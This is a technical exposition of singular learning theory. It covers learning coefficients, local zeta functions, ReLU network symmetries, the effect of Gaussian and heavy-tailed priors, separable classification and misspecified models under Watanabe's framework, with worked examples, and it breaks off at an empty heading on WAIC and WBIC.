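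The same reasoning covers every ReLU regression network with a single Gaussian input when the true output comes from another such network. The squared error is quadratic in x between neighbouring kinks, so its integral there combines the Gaussian density and the error function, both evaluated at the two kinks. The kinks are semialgebraic functions of the weights, so K is jointly definable in all the weights, even if they are unbounded.

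No general theorem is available for two or more Gaussian inputs, or for two or more parameters in the volume function. Opris describes such questions as "quite open". *Mellin transforms of power-constructible functions* (Cluckers, Comte and colleagues, 2023) cites results suggesting that no single o-minimal structure may contain all these integrals.

They do find a class that allows irrational powers and is closed under integration. It consists of sums of products of real powers and logarithms of positive subanalytic functions. The class allows an irrational power of a subanalytic function, but not an arbitrary subanalytic function of an irrational power. Soufflet constructed an integral of the second type whose expansion in powers and logarithms diverges. The integral also lies outside the structure with the exponential function.

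Suppose all the irrational powers are algebraic numbers, such as √2. According to Cluckers and colleagues, Kaiser showed in 2012 that integrals of functions built from such powers and subanalytic functions, composed in any order, are definable with exponentials. If K is built this way, with any number of parameters, and the prior is uniform on a box, then v is definable. So log v(ε)/log ε is definable too and has a limit as ε → 0. The learning coefficient therefore exists, even where nobody has a formula for it.

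Cluckers, Comte and Servi (2023), in *Parametric Fourier and Mellin transforms of power-constructible functions*, add oscillating exponentials such as e^(ix) and again obtain a class of functions closed under integration, with expansions in powers and logarithms. Gaussian densities need real exponentials, which behave differently. For example, every term in such an expansion of exp(−1/(2w²)) at w = 0 is zero.

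### Smooth and quasianalytic losses

The loss of relu(wx − 1) has derivatives of every order, all zero at w = 0, so smoothness cannot replace analyticity as an assumption. Smoothness does rule out some other losses, such as |w|^√2. If a smooth function of one variable is zero at the origin but has a nonzero derivative of some order there, it equals w^k times a function that is nonzero near the origin, so λ = 1/k.

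With two parameters, smoothness still controls the exponent but not the power of the logarithm. Kamimoto and Nose (2018), in *Non-polar singularities of local zeta functions in some smooth case*, cite a theorem of Greenblatt that gives the exponent in suitable coordinates. One plots the powers that appear in the Taylor series and reads off the exponent from the resulting polygon, so it is rational. They then study a family of smooth functions that includes

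K(x, y) = y² + exp(−1/|x|^p)

for p > 0. Under a uniform prior on the square [−1, 1]², the condition K ≤ ε restricts |y| to about √ε and |x| to about (log 1/ε)^(−1/p). Hence

v(ε) ~ √ε (log 1/ε)^(−1/p)

and the penalty is ½ log n + (1/p) log log n. An analytic loss can only have a term in log log n that lowers the penalty, because m is at least one. The case p = 2 has a close relative among networks. A constant c plus relu(wx − 1), with a Gaussian input and a true output of zero, has a loss comparable to c² plus the flat function above, and its penalty is ½ log n + ½ log log n.

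Kamimoto and Nose reach this behaviour through the zeta function ζ(z) from Watanabe's proof. As z approaches −1/2 from the right, they find that ζ grows like (2z + 1)^(−(1−1/p)) when p > 1, grows logarithmically when p = 1, and stays bounded when p < 1. None of these is a pole. For exp(−1/|w|) one can see the singularity directly, because near z = 0

ζ(z) = 1 + z log z − 0.42z + ⋯

The function stays finite at zero, but the logarithm prevents analytic continuation across that point. There is no pole there, so a method that obtains λ and m from the order of a pole does not apply.

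Kamimoto, Mizuno and Nose (2026), in *Analytic continuation of local zeta functions to a slit complex plane*, ask whether such singularities always stay on the negative real axis, as they do for analytic losses. They state a theorem that this holds in one variable whenever K has a continuous nonzero derivative away from zero and K/K′ has a limit on each side. They know of no continuous K for which it fails.

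The oscillating loss K(w) = w²(2 + sin log|w|) is a counterexample. Its derivative is nonzero away from zero, and K/K′ tends to zero. Substituting w = e^(−y) turns the zeta function into an integral of e^(−(2z+1)y) against a function of y with period 2π. The integral has poles at z = −1/2 ± i/2, which correspond to the oscillation in the volume function. The proof goes wrong where it replaces a continuous function with a polynomial. The polynomial depends on the order of the derivative, but the proof treats it as fixed when taking that order to infinity.

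Kamimoto has constructed a partial resolution of singularities for smooth functions in two dimensions. Nose (2022) describes in *Meromorphic continuation and non-polar singularities of local zeta functions* how it brings every non-flat smooth function into a model form near each point. This form is a monomial times a nonvanishing factor, plus a flat function, which is absent for an analytic loss. *Meromorphy of local zeta functions in smooth model cases* (2019) studies functions of this form.

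A class of smooth functions is quasianalytic if it contains no flat functions, meaning nonzero functions whose Taylor series vanishes at a point. The best-known examples are Denjoy–Carleman classes, which limit how fast derivatives grow with their order. Bierstone and Milman's *Resolution of singularities in Denjoy-Carleman classes* shows that Hironaka's method extends to quasianalytic classes of this type that are closed under differentiation. A loss in such a class becomes a monomial times a nonvanishing factor after a change of coordinates, so the volume function again has a rational λ and a positive integer m. Rolin, Speissegger and Wilkie used a simple version of this resolution to prove that these classes generate o-minimal structures.

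*Sharp Estimates for Blowing Down Functions in a Denjoy-Carleman Class* (2020) shows that translating a result back to the original coordinates after resolution can require a larger class of functions, with faster-growing derivatives. This does not affect λ or m, which depend only on the monomials. But quasianalytic resolution does not apply to the Gaussian unit, because its loss is flat at w = 0 without being zero nearby.

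## Weights that can grow without limit: rescaling symmetries and Gaussian priors

Watanabe's theorems assume that the weights lie in a compact set, whereas a Gaussian prior allows weights of any size. Whether this difference matters depends on how the excess loss behaves far from the origin. When a ReLU network can express the truth, its rescaling symmetry makes the optimal set unbounded, but this causes little difficulty under a Gaussian prior. When a classifier is trained on perfectly separable data, no optimal parameter exists, and the prior determines how fast the free energy grows.

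### What compactness does in the proof

The learning coefficient λ is a minimum over coordinate patches, so the proof needs finitely many of them. Watanabe's 2024 review gets a finite number because W is compact and the resolution map is proper. With infinitely many patches, the candidates for λ might have no smallest value, or the volumes of the patches might add up to infinity.

The statistical half uses compactness to discard parameters that fit badly. Watanabe's 2012 paper writes η_n(w) for the sum of K(w) − f(X_i, w) over the data, divided by √n. Where K(w) ≥ n^(−r), for some r below 1/2,

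nK_n(w) ≥ n^(1−r) − √n sup|η_n|

On a compact set the supremum stays bounded in probability, so the first term dominates and the region contributes an exponentially small amount to the free energy integral. On an unbounded set the supremum can be infinite, even when the model is a Gaussian with unknown mean a and the true mean is zero, because K − f = ax. The infinite supremum is harmless in this example because K = a²/2 grows faster than the fluctuation, but this needs a separate proof.

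Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, explains the assumption by saying that infinity is in general a singularity, even when the log likelihood ratio is analytic at every finite parameter. His example is the regression function a sin(bx) with a true output of zero. If b is unbounded, a suitable frequency brings the curve arbitrarily close to almost any finite data set, so no best fit exists. Bayesian averaging is less sensitive to the lack of a bound. The excess loss is comparable to a² min(b², 1), so Gaussian priors on a and b give λ = 1/2 and m = 2, the same values as on a bounded square.

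Watanabe adds that if infinity is not a singularity, one can attach it to the parameter space as an extra point and treat the result as compact. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* states the condition that f must extend to an analytic function near infinity. It also notes that computers bound the weights anyway. Watanabe (2006), in *Singularities in Learning Theory*, instead requires the prior to vanish outside a compact set. A Gaussian prior does not satisfy this requirement.

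### One ReLU unit with two weights

Let the network compute a relu(wx) plus Gaussian noise of variance one, with x uniform on [−1, 1], and let the true output be relu(x). For w > 0 the output is aw relu(x), so

K = (aw − 1)²/12

For w < 0 the unit is active on the wrong inputs, so K is at least 1/12. The optimal set is the branch of the hyperbola aw = 1 with w > 0, which extends to infinity in both directions.

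With a flat prior on the whole plane, the posterior cannot be normalized, however much data there is. The strip where |aw − 1| ≤ δ has width 2δ/w at each w, and the integral of 2δ/w diverges logarithmically at both ends, so every set of near-optimal parameters has infinite area.

To see what a Gaussian prior does, we separate the product of the weights from their ratio. For positive weights, put

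w = √s e^r and a = √s e^(−r)

Then aw = s, and the area element da dw equals ds dr. The data depend on s alone. The coordinate r runs along the rescaling symmetry, and a flat prior spreads evenly over its infinite length. For a standard Gaussian prior, (a² + w²)/2 = s cosh 2r, so the density in these coordinates is

exp(−s cosh 2r)/(2π)

This falls off extremely fast in r. Integrating over r gives K₀(s)/(2π), where K₀ is a modified Bessel function (the subscript distinguishes it from the excess loss). At s = 1 its value is 0.421, and the volume function is

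v(ε) ≈ 0.46√ε

so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. After the integration over r, the posterior for s is that of a regular model with one parameter, and classical theory gives F_n = nS_n + ½ log n + O_p(1) without any bound on the weights.

The prior density in r is highest when the weights are balanced, at a = w = 1. It falls to 0.32 of its peak value at w = 2 and to less than 0.001 of it at w = 4. More data never narrow this distribution, because the likelihood does not depend on r.

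### A true output of zero

If the true output is zero, K = a²w²/12 for either sign of w, and the optimal set is the cross formed by the two axes, again unbounded. Counting all four combinations of signs, the product s = aw of two standard normal variables has density K₀(|s|)/π. Near zero, K₀(s) is approximately log(2/s) − 0.58. With δ = √(12ε), this gives

v(ε) ≈ (2δ/π)(log(2/δ) + 0.42)

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

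The logarithm measures the length of the interval in the rescaling direction that the prior barely suppresses. For small s, the factor exp(−s cosh 2r) stays close to one until e^(2|r|) reaches about 2/s, then falls rapidly toward zero, so the interval has length about log(2/s). The interval is short at s = 1, but it grows without limit as s goes to zero, and this growth raises the multiplicity to 2.

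The argument extends to a chain of L linear units, which multiplies x by the product of L weights. For a given small product s, the logarithms of the weights can vary over a region of dimension L − 1 and volume (log 1/s)^(L−1)/(L−1)!. The density of the product near zero contains the same factor, so λ = 1/2 and m = L. For a chain of ReLU units with L ≥ 3, λ = 0 instead, because a negative weight in the middle makes the output zero.

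The bounded term in the asymptotic formula cannot be ignored when L is large. For L = 10 and a million data points, ½ log n − 9 log log n is about −17, but −log v can never be negative. The bounded term contains log(9!) + 9 log 2, which is about 19.

### Larger ReLU networks

In a larger network every hidden unit has its own rescaling symmetry, and permuting the units of a layer also leaves the function unchanged. Any further symmetry would enlarge the optimal set and could lower λ. Several groups have therefore tried to work out when the parameters are identifiable, meaning that the function determines them up to rescaling and permutation.

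Grillo and Montúfar (2026) review earlier results on identifiable parameters in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*. Phuong and Lampert proved in 2020 that networks whose layers never get wider have an open set of parameters that are identifiable among generic ones. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) showed that parameters without further symmetries exist whenever no layer is narrower than the input. Grillo and Montúfar require only that the input layer and each hidden layer have at least two units, and they prove that such networks have parameters that are identifiable among all parameters. It follows that the number of independent directions in which such a network's function can change is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units.

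This result gives a learning coefficient. Take a teacher from the open set of identifiable parameters, a student with the same architecture, and inputs whose density is positive everywhere. Where the number of independent directions is at its maximum, K grows quadratically in all directions except the rescalings. For d parameters and H hidden units, on any bounded box with the teacher in its interior,

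λ = (d − H)/2 and m = 1

The earlier teacher with 91 parameters and 10 hidden units has λ = 40.5, so the improved upper bound is exact for this student. The optimal set consists of 5! × 5! = 14,400 permuted copies of a ten-dimensional surface, and the number of copies affects only the bounded term.

Grillo and Montúfar also construct an open set of teacher parameters from which no unit can be removed, but which still have a continuous family of equivalent parameters that rescaling alone does not produce. If the family adds k dimensions to the optimal set, λ is at most (d − H − k)/2. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* gives examples in which the parameters for a single function form disconnected pieces, and others in which the number of independent directions in which the function can change varies among those parameters. The local learning coefficient may then vary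 over the optimal set too.

Experiments by Grigsby and colleagues suggest that depth makes further symmetries common. At random initialization, the probability that a network has none falls towards zero as the network gets deeper, and rises towards one as the layers and the input get wider.

For one hidden layer the classification is complete. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, finds that, apart from the immediate symmetries such as rescaling, permutation and the merging or removal of redundant units, only one family remains. It comes from the identity relu(x) − relu(−x) = x. For instance,

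relu(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + relu(−x₁ − 1) + relu(−x₂ − 1) − 6

equals

relu(2 − x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₁ + 1) + relu(x₂ + 1) − 10

All three units have reversed direction, which is possible because their weight vectors sum to zero. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) summarises an older theorem as ruling out extra symmetries in two-layer networks unless two units share a boundary. That summary is too strong, because the three boundaries here are different lines. The exception is rare, though, since Ramakrishnan proves that parameters without it are dense.

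Deeper networks have equivalences that no change to a single layer can explain. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives a network with two hidden layers that computes the same function as one with a single hidden layer. According to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), nobody had a general description of all equivalent parameters beyond one hidden layer. Without one, we cannot simply write down the set of optimal parameters, even for a realizable truth.

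### Where gradient descent ends up on the hyperbola

Gradient descent has no prior, so its starting point determines which of the equivalent weights it reaches. Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks*, study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For every hidden unit, the sum of squared incoming weights minus the sum of squared outgoing weights stays constant during training, because the loss does not change along the rescaling direction and the gradient therefore has no component in that direction.

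For the unit a relu(wx), gradient flow conserves w² − a². Starting from w = 2 and a = 0, it follows the curve w² − a² = 4 until it meets the hyperbola aw = 1, at w ≈ 2.06 and a ≈ 0.49. On this hyperbola, the Gaussian prior favours w = a = 1, but gradient flow does not move the weights towards that point. Weight decay does, by adding (μ/2)(a² + w²) to the loss. It makes w² − a² shrink like e^(−2μt), at a rate that does not depend on the data.

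The curves of constant balance can have singular points. Nurisso and colleagues prove that these occur where zero weights cut a group of hidden units off from both input and output, and that the balances of the units in the group must sum to exactly zero, which has probability zero under the usual random initializations. Even when the sum is zero, gradient flow cannot reach such a point in finite time. In the single-unit case, only the curve w² = a² has a singular point, the origin. If the true output is zero, gradient flow from a = w approaches the origin like √(3/t).

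These singularities differ from those in Watanabe's theory, which belong to the set where K = 0. For the true output relu(x), that set is a smooth hyperbola, but the curve w² = a² is singular at the origin whatever the true output is. Results about one kind therefore do not automatically apply to the other.

A penalty on the weights can lead training to the singular points. Nurisso and colleagues trained small networks on a breast cancer data set. A penalty designed for the purpose disconnected about 18 of 20 hidden units in one network, and an L1 penalty did almost as well. Every unit stayed active with an L2 penalty or with no penalty. They do not explain the effect of L1, but the one-input network suggests a reason. For weights a and w with a given product s, the smallest L2 penalty, (a² + w²)/2, is s, and the smallest L1 penalty, |a| + |w|, is 2√s. Splitting one unit into two equal copies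 leaves the L2 penalty at s but raises the L1 penalty to about 2.8√s, so only L1 favours a single unit over several copies.

### Labels that no finite weight can match

Rescaling sends the weights to infinity along a set where K is zero. In classification K can also approach zero only at infinity. Let x be uniform on [−1, 1], let the label be the sign of x, and let the model give the label +1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). This is logistic regression with one weight. The correct label always gets probability 1/(1 + e^(−w|x|)), so the expected log loss is

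L(w) = ∫₀¹ log(1 + e^(−wx)) dx = (1/w) ∫₀^w log(1 + e^(−u)) du

As w grows, the last integral tends to c = π²/12 ≈ 0.822, so L(w) = c/w for large w, up to an exponentially small correction. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so the optimal set is empty. We measure the excess loss K from this limit, which gives K = L. Increasing w raises the model's confidence but does not change its classifications, which are correct for every w > 0.

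The theory still does not cover the example if we add infinity as an extra point. In the coordinate t = 1/w, the log likelihood ratio f for a given x is log(1 + e^(−|x|/t)), which is flat at t = 0 and so has no analytic extension there. The standard form also fails. Only inputs within about t of zero contribute to the loss, so f/√K becomes a narrower and taller bump as t shrinks, as it did for two merging ReLU units.

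**Gaussian prior.** The labels contain no noise, so nS_n is zero and the whole free energy is penalty. If we replace the random loss by its mean, the penalty under a standard Gaussian prior is minus the logarithm of the integral of

exp(−cn/w − w²/2)/√(2π)

The exponent is a compromise between the data, which favour large weights, and the prior, which favours small ones. Its derivative vanishes when w³ = cn. At that point cn/w = w², so the exponent equals −(3/2)w², and

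F_n ≈ (3/2)(cn)^(2/3)

Integrating over the peak adds only ½ log 3. At n = 1,000, the posterior centres on w = 9.4 and the penalty is about 132, compared with about 3.5 for a regular model with one parameter. As n grows, the posterior's centre moves outwards like n^(1/3), while its width stays near 0.58 instead of shrinking.

The mean square of f is approximately 0.30/w and its mean is c/w, so the total loss at the posterior's centre has a standard deviation of √(n(0.30/w − c²/w²)), or about 4.9 at n = 1,000. This grows like n^(1/3) for large n, so the random fluctuations in the free energy are unbounded, unlike in Watanabe's theorem. The expected generalization error is close to K at the posterior's centre, approximately 0.88n^(−1/3), compared with λ/n in the standard theory.

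The rule of thumb that the penalty is close to −log v(1/n) also fails. An excess loss of at most ε requires w ≥ c/ε, which has a Gaussian probability of roughly exp(−c²/(2ε²)). The learning coefficient is therefore infinite, and −log v(1/1,000) is about 340,000. The actual penalty is much smaller because the posterior has an excess loss of 0.088 per data point instead of 0.001. Clarke and Barron's inequality already covers this case, because it bounds the expected penalty by nε − log v(ε) for every ε, not only ε = 1/n.

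**Priors with heavier tails.** Suppose instead that the prior density falls off like w^(−1−α) for large w. The probability that w exceeds c/ε is then proportional to ε^α, so λ = α. Substituting u = cn/w turns the free energy integral into a gamma function:

∫ e^(−cn/w) w^(−1−α) dw = (cn)^(−α) Γ(α)

The penalty is α log n plus a bounded term. For a Cauchy prior, which has α = 1, it is about 7.9 at n = 1,000, compared with 132 for the Gaussian. The bound λ ≤ d/2 fails because α can exceed 1/2. That bound relies on an optimal parameter with prior mass around it, and no such parameter exists here.

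Under this prior the important weights are of order n, so only inputs within a distance of order 1/n from zero affect the posterior, and a bounded number of data points fall there. Their distances from zero, multiplied by n, behave like the points of a Poisson process, a purely random scatter on the half-line. The limit of the bounded term depends on those few points, whereas the corresponding limit in Watanabe's theorem depends on a Gaussian process.

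The loss is the same function of w in both calculations. In Watanabe's setting, changing one smooth positive prior for another affects only the bounded term. When the optimum lies at infinity, the tail of the prior takes over the role that the geometry of K plays there. In the coordinate t = 1/w, the standard Gaussian becomes

exp(−1/(2t²))/(t²√(2π))

which is flat at the optimum t = 0. In *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, Watanabe uses almost the same function, exp(−1/‖w‖²), to show why his assumptions exclude some smooth priors. If such a prior vanishes at the only optimal parameter, he warns, the errors may not be proportional to 1/n.

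How large the weights must be also depends on how close the inputs come to the boundary between the classes. If every input is at least γ from zero, K shrinks like e^(−γw), and much smaller weights suffice.

| Inputs | Leading penalty, standard Gaussian prior | Leading penalty, prior with tail w^(−1−α) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | (3/2)(cn)^(2/3) | α log n |
| Uniform, with the gap from −γ to γ removed | (log n)²/(2γ²) | α log log n |

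The Gaussian entry in the last row is accurate only for very large n. With γ = 1/2 and n = 1,000, the formula gives 95, but direct calculation gives about 33.

A hard bound B on the weight restores compactness, but the loss then never falls below c/B. The best parameter is on the boundary of the set, and the free energy eventually grows in proportion to n. With a Gaussian prior, the bound has no noticeable effect until n is about B³. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers impose such a bound, at about 3.4 × 10³⁸, but the compact theory is still not relevant because the bound would have no noticeable effect without more than 10¹¹⁵ data points.

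Label noise is a more realistic remedy. Flipping 1 percent of the labels at random changes the expected loss to approximately c/w + 0.005w. This loss has an ordinary quadratic minimum at w ≈ 12.8, and the penalty eventually grows like ½ log n.

### Weight decay and depth

The same happens with classifiers trained with the cross-entropy loss (the log loss used here) whenever they can separate the training data. Without weight decay, gradient flow on the expected loss satisfies dw/dt = c/w², so w grows like (3ct)^(1/3). On a finite data set, w eventually grows more slowly, like (log t)/x_min, where x_min is the smallest |x| in the data.

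Weight decay stops the growth, but its usual form corresponds to a prior that narrows as the data set grows. Practitioners typically add (μ/2)w² to the average loss and keep μ the same for every data set size n, which is equivalent to a Gaussian prior with variance 1/(nμ). The minimum is then at w = (c/μ)^(1/3), about 4.3 for μ = 0.01, and the loss stays near 0.19 however large n is. A fixed standard Gaussian prior corresponds to μ = 1/n.

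Watanabe's 2024 review describes a common alternative, tuning the width of the prior to reduce the free energy or an estimate of the generalization error. On separable data, no finite width minimizes the free energy. At n = 1,000, raising the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 1,000 lowers the penalty from 132 to about 1.9. As the width tends to infinity, the penalty approaches log 2, because the prior still puts half of its probability on weights with the wrong sign.

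Depth makes the tail of the prior heavier without any change to the individual weights. Let the classifier's single weight w be a product of L weights, each with a standard Gaussian prior. The cheapest way to produce a large w is to make all the factors equal, which costs (L/2)w^(2/L) in the exponent. For L = 2 this gives the e^(−w) tail of the Bessel density. Balancing the cost against cn/w gives

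F_n ≈ (1 + L/2)(cn)^(2/(L+2))

At n = 1,000 the leading term falls from 132 for one layer to 57 for two and 37 for three.

The same exponent holds for ReLU networks without biases. Multiplying every weight in L layers by k multiplies the output by k^L, so scaling up the weights can reduce the loss of a network that separates the classes. If the network's outputs have a positive, bounded density at the boundary between the classes, the loss is of order k^(−L) and the Gaussian prior adds a penalty of order k². Jensen's inequality then bounds the expected free energy by a multiple of n^(2/(L+2)). Methods that estimate local learning coefficients add a Gaussian term centred on the trained weights to keep the weights from drifting towards infinity or along rescaling directions.

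## A true distribution outside the model: when fluctuations outgrow the loss

When the true distribution lies outside the model, Watanabe's theorems still apply if the log likelihood ratio f has relatively finite variance, meaning that its mean square is at most a constant times the excess loss K. Without this bound, noise in the data can outweigh the excess loss, even in an analytic model with one bounded parameter. The free energy then changes by a power of n, which eventually exceeds any multiple of log n.

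### A model that curves around the truth

Watanabe constructed such a model in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, which first appeared in 2010. The truth is the standard normal distribution in the plane, centred at the origin. The model is a normal distribution of the same shape, centred at

(a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1))

The squared distance from the origin to this centre is a⁴ + 1, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is half of that. The best parameter is therefore a = 0, where the divergence is still 1/2, and

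K(a) = a⁴/2

Near a = 0, the centre moves along a curve that almost coincides with the unit circle around the truth. Changing a slightly therefore moves the model's distribution noticeably but hardly changes its distance from the truth.

For a data point (x, y), the log likelihood ratio is

f = −ax − h(a)y + a⁴/2

where h(a) = √(a⁴ − a² + 1) − 1, which is close to −a²/2. Since x and y have mean zero, the mean of f is a⁴/2. Its mean square is approximately a², because of the term −ax. The ratio of mean square to mean is about 2/a², which grows without limit as a approaches zero, so relatively finite variance fails.

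The standard form fails too, because f/√K is approximately −√2 x/a, and with a single parameter no change of coordinates can make this quotient finite at a = 0. The merged ReLU pair satisfied the variance bound, so it lacked the standard form for a different reason.

### Where the posterior settles

Let ξ₁ and ξ₂ be the sums of the x and y values, each divided by √n. They are independent standard normal variables, and

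nK_n(a) = na⁴/2 − √n a ξ₁ − √n h(a) ξ₂

The last term is smaller than the others for large n. Without it, the minimum satisfies 2na³ = √n ξ₁, so

a* = (ξ₁/(2√n))^(1/3)

which is of order n^(−1/6). (Watanabe's paper prints order n^(−1/3) at one point, but its later formulas use the correct value.)

At n = 1,000,000 and ξ₁ = 1, the minimum is at a* = 0.079. Moving there from a = 0 adds about 20 to the expected total loss, but the noise term subtracts about 79. The posterior's standard deviation is about 0.005, so it puts almost no probability near the best parameter, a = 0. The sign of a* depends only on the noise.

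Write L₀ for the expected loss at a = 0. Averaging over data sets gives

E[F_n] = nL₀ − 0.495n^(1/3) + ⅓ log n + O(1)

for a prior that is positive near zero. The volume function for a⁴/2 gives λ = 1/4, so Watanabe's theorem would have predicted ¼ log n and no power of n. The coefficient 1/3 comes from the posterior's width, which is of order n^(−1/3).

### Why averaging beats the best parameter

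The Gibbs error is the expected excess loss of a learner who draws one parameter from the posterior and predicts with it. To leading order, this is the average of K(a*). Since

E|ξ₁|^(4/3) = 2^(2/3) Γ(7/6)/√π ≈ 0.831

the Gibbs error is

½ × 2^(−4/3) × 0.831 × n^(−2/3) ≈ 0.165n^(−2/3)

Watanabe's printed constant gives 0.415 instead, because it omits the factor 2^(−4/3). The same omission makes all the printed error coefficients too large by a factor of about 2.52, but the exponent −2/3 is correct.

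Averaging the predicted distributions over the posterior, as a Bayesian learner does, reduces the loss by half the average posterior variance of f, which is 0.330n^(−2/3). The Bayes prediction therefore has an average excess loss of

−0.165n^(−2/3)

so it outperforms every single parameter in the model, including the best one.

This is possible because the average of several points on an arc lies inside the arc, closer to the centre of the circle. If the posterior has standard deviation s along the curve, averaging moves the centre of the prediction towards the truth by about s²/2, which lowers the loss by about s²/2. Averaging also widens the prediction along the curve, but this raises the loss by only about s⁴/4. The averaged distribution is not in the model, so its loss can be lower than the best parameter's.

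The free energy confirms the result. Each additional data point changes the term −0.495n^(1/3) by −0.165n^(−2/3), which is the average excess loss of the next Bayes prediction. Raising the likelihood to a power β before averaging over parameters changes this excess loss to (½ − 1/β) × 0.330n^(−2/3), so averaging beats the best parameter only for β below 2.

When the standard theory applies, averaging helps less. At β = 1, the Gibbs error is (λ + ν)/n, where ν is the singular fluctuation. Averaging removes ν/n and leaves a positive error of λ/n.

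### The renormalizable condition

Watanabe calls a pair of truth and model renormalizable if there are positive constants A and ε such that

L(w) − L₀ ≥ A D(p₀‖p_w)

whenever D(p₀‖p_w) ≤ ε. Here D(p₀‖p_w) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the optimal distribution p₀ to the model's distribution at w. The condition requires any noticeable departure from p₀ to raise the expected loss in proportion. In the example, the divergence on the right is about a²/2, while the left side is only a⁴/2.

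The condition leads to a variance bound. Because both p₀ and p_w integrate to one,

D(p₀‖p_w) = ∫ p₀(x) (f + e^(−f) − 1) dx

For small f, the bracket is at least a positive multiple of f², so the excess loss is at least a constant times the mean square of f under p₀. Relatively finite variance uses the mean square under the truth q instead. The two versions are equivalent if, for example, q/p₀ lies between two positive constants.

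To recover the standard form, we first use resolution of singularities to write K = u^(2k). We then fix all coordinates except u₁ and expand f as a power series in u₁, whose coefficients are functions of x. If the series started with a power u₁^i below u₁^(k₁), the mean square of f would be of order u₁^(2i), which is much larger than K for small u₁ and violates the bound. Every term therefore has a factor of u₁^(k₁), which we can divide out. Repeating this for each coordinate gives f = u^k a(x, u), where a is analytic.

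If the truth is realizable, p₀ equals q and the two sides of the renormalizable condition are the same divergence, so A = 1 works. If the optimum is regular, then near w₀ L(w) − L₀ is at least a positive multiple of ‖w − w₀‖² and D(p₀‖p_w) is at most another such multiple, so some finite A works here too. The condition can therefore fail only when the truth is unrealizable and the optimum is singular, and it still holds for some such truths.

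With one parameter, the severity of the failure depends on two exponents. Suppose K grows like |a|^p, and the root mean square of f grows like |a|^q with q ≤ p/2. The posterior settles where n|a|^p and √n|a|^q are comparable, which gives an excess loss of order

n^(−p/(2(p−q)))

In the standard case, q = p/2 and the exponent is −1. In Watanabe's example, p = 4 and q = 1, so the exponent is −2/3. As q approaches zero, the exponent approaches −1/2.

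### Two equally good distributions

The exponent −1/2 occurs when two different distributions fit the truth equally well. The relatively finite variance condition excludes this case when applied to any pair of optimal parameters. The log likelihood ratio of the two distributions has mean zero, so the condition's bound forces its mean square to be zero too, which makes the distributions identical.

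Suppose the truth is N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model contains only N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), each with prior probability 1/2. Both have divergence 1/2 from the truth. Let S be the sum of the data. Up to a constant, the total loss of N(1, 1) is −S and that of N(−1, 1) is S. Averaging the two likelihoods therefore gives

F_n = nL̄_n − log cosh S

where L̄_n is the average of the two models' losses on the data. Since S has standard deviation √n, the last term is about −|S| + log 2. Its average is −0.798√n + log 2, or about −79 at n = 10,000.

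The Bayes prediction has an average excess loss of −0.399/√n. Most data sets contribute almost nothing to this average, because the posterior concentrates on one of the two distributions and either one has expected loss L₀ on new data. The gain comes from the rare data sets in which S is close to zero, where the posterior gives the two distributions similar weight. An equal mixture has an expected loss about 0.37 below that of either distribution alone.

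Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, derive the general formula for finitely many optimal distributions, each of which satisfies the variance bound near its own parameters:

E[F_n] = nL₀ − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + O(1)

The constant μ is the expected maximum of a set of Gaussian variables, one for each optimal distribution. With two optimal distributions, μ = √(V/2π), where V is the variance of their log likelihood ratio. λ̂ and m̂ are averages of the distributions' coefficients and multiplicities, weighted by the probability that each distribution fits the data best. If the expected generalization error has an expansion, its leading term is −μ/(2√n).

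They attribute the lower generalization error to the posterior concentrating on whichever optimal distribution best fits the data. This explains the lower free energy, which measures fit to the observed data, but not the better predictions on independent data, where every optimal distribution has the same expected loss. Those better predictions require mixing optimal distributions, as the two-distribution example shows.

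Their numerical test uses a neural network with one sigmoid unit, σ(ax + b), and inputs uniform on [−2, 2]. The true output rises from 0 to 1, stays at 1, and falls back to 0, symmetrically about x = 0. A single sigmoid can follow either the rise or the fall, so there are two optimal parameters, (5.13, 7.71) and (−5.13, 7.71). For n between 100 and 600, the difference between the simulated free energy and the formula without its O(1) term stayed roughly constant. (The printed prior allows a only between 0 and 20, which would exclude the second optimum. It is presumably a misprint for −10 to 10.)

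Such ties can arise from symmetry as well as by numerical coincidence. If a task has a symmetry that a small network cannot reproduce, the mirror image of a best solution is another best solution, as in the sigmoid example.

### When the optimum is regular

A truth outside the model causes no such trouble when the optimum is regular. Watanabe (2009), in *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case*, shows that then

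λ = d/2 and ν = ½ tr(IJ⁻¹)

Here I is the covariance matrix of the gradient of the log likelihood at the optimal parameter, J is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss there, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the truth is realizable, then I = J and ν is also d/2, while misspecification changes ν but not λ.

For instance, let the model be N(a, 1) and the truth N(0, s²). With a flat prior, the posterior is normal around the sample mean with variance 1/n, and the Bayes prediction has variance 1 + 1/n. Its average excess loss is exactly ½ log(1 + 1/n) for every s, which is approximately λ/n = 1/(2n). The average training error is (½ − s²)/n, which depends on s because ν = s²/2. If we predict with only the best-fitting mean, the average excess loss is s²/(2n), which for s = 3 is nine times the Bayes prediction's.

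The constant ν also measures how close a regular model is to failure. Changing the centre in Watanabe's first example to

(a, √(1 − (1 − 2η)a² + a⁴))

with a small positive η gives K = ηa² + a⁴/2. This model is regular, with λ = 1/2 and ν = 1/(4η). The regular formulas become accurate only when n is well above 1/(4η³). For η = 0.01 this threshold is 250,000, and ν is 25. Well below it, the errors still follow the n^(−2/3) law. Exact failure requires a coincidence, but at realistic sample sizes a near miss has almost the same effect.

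### WAIC and WBIC

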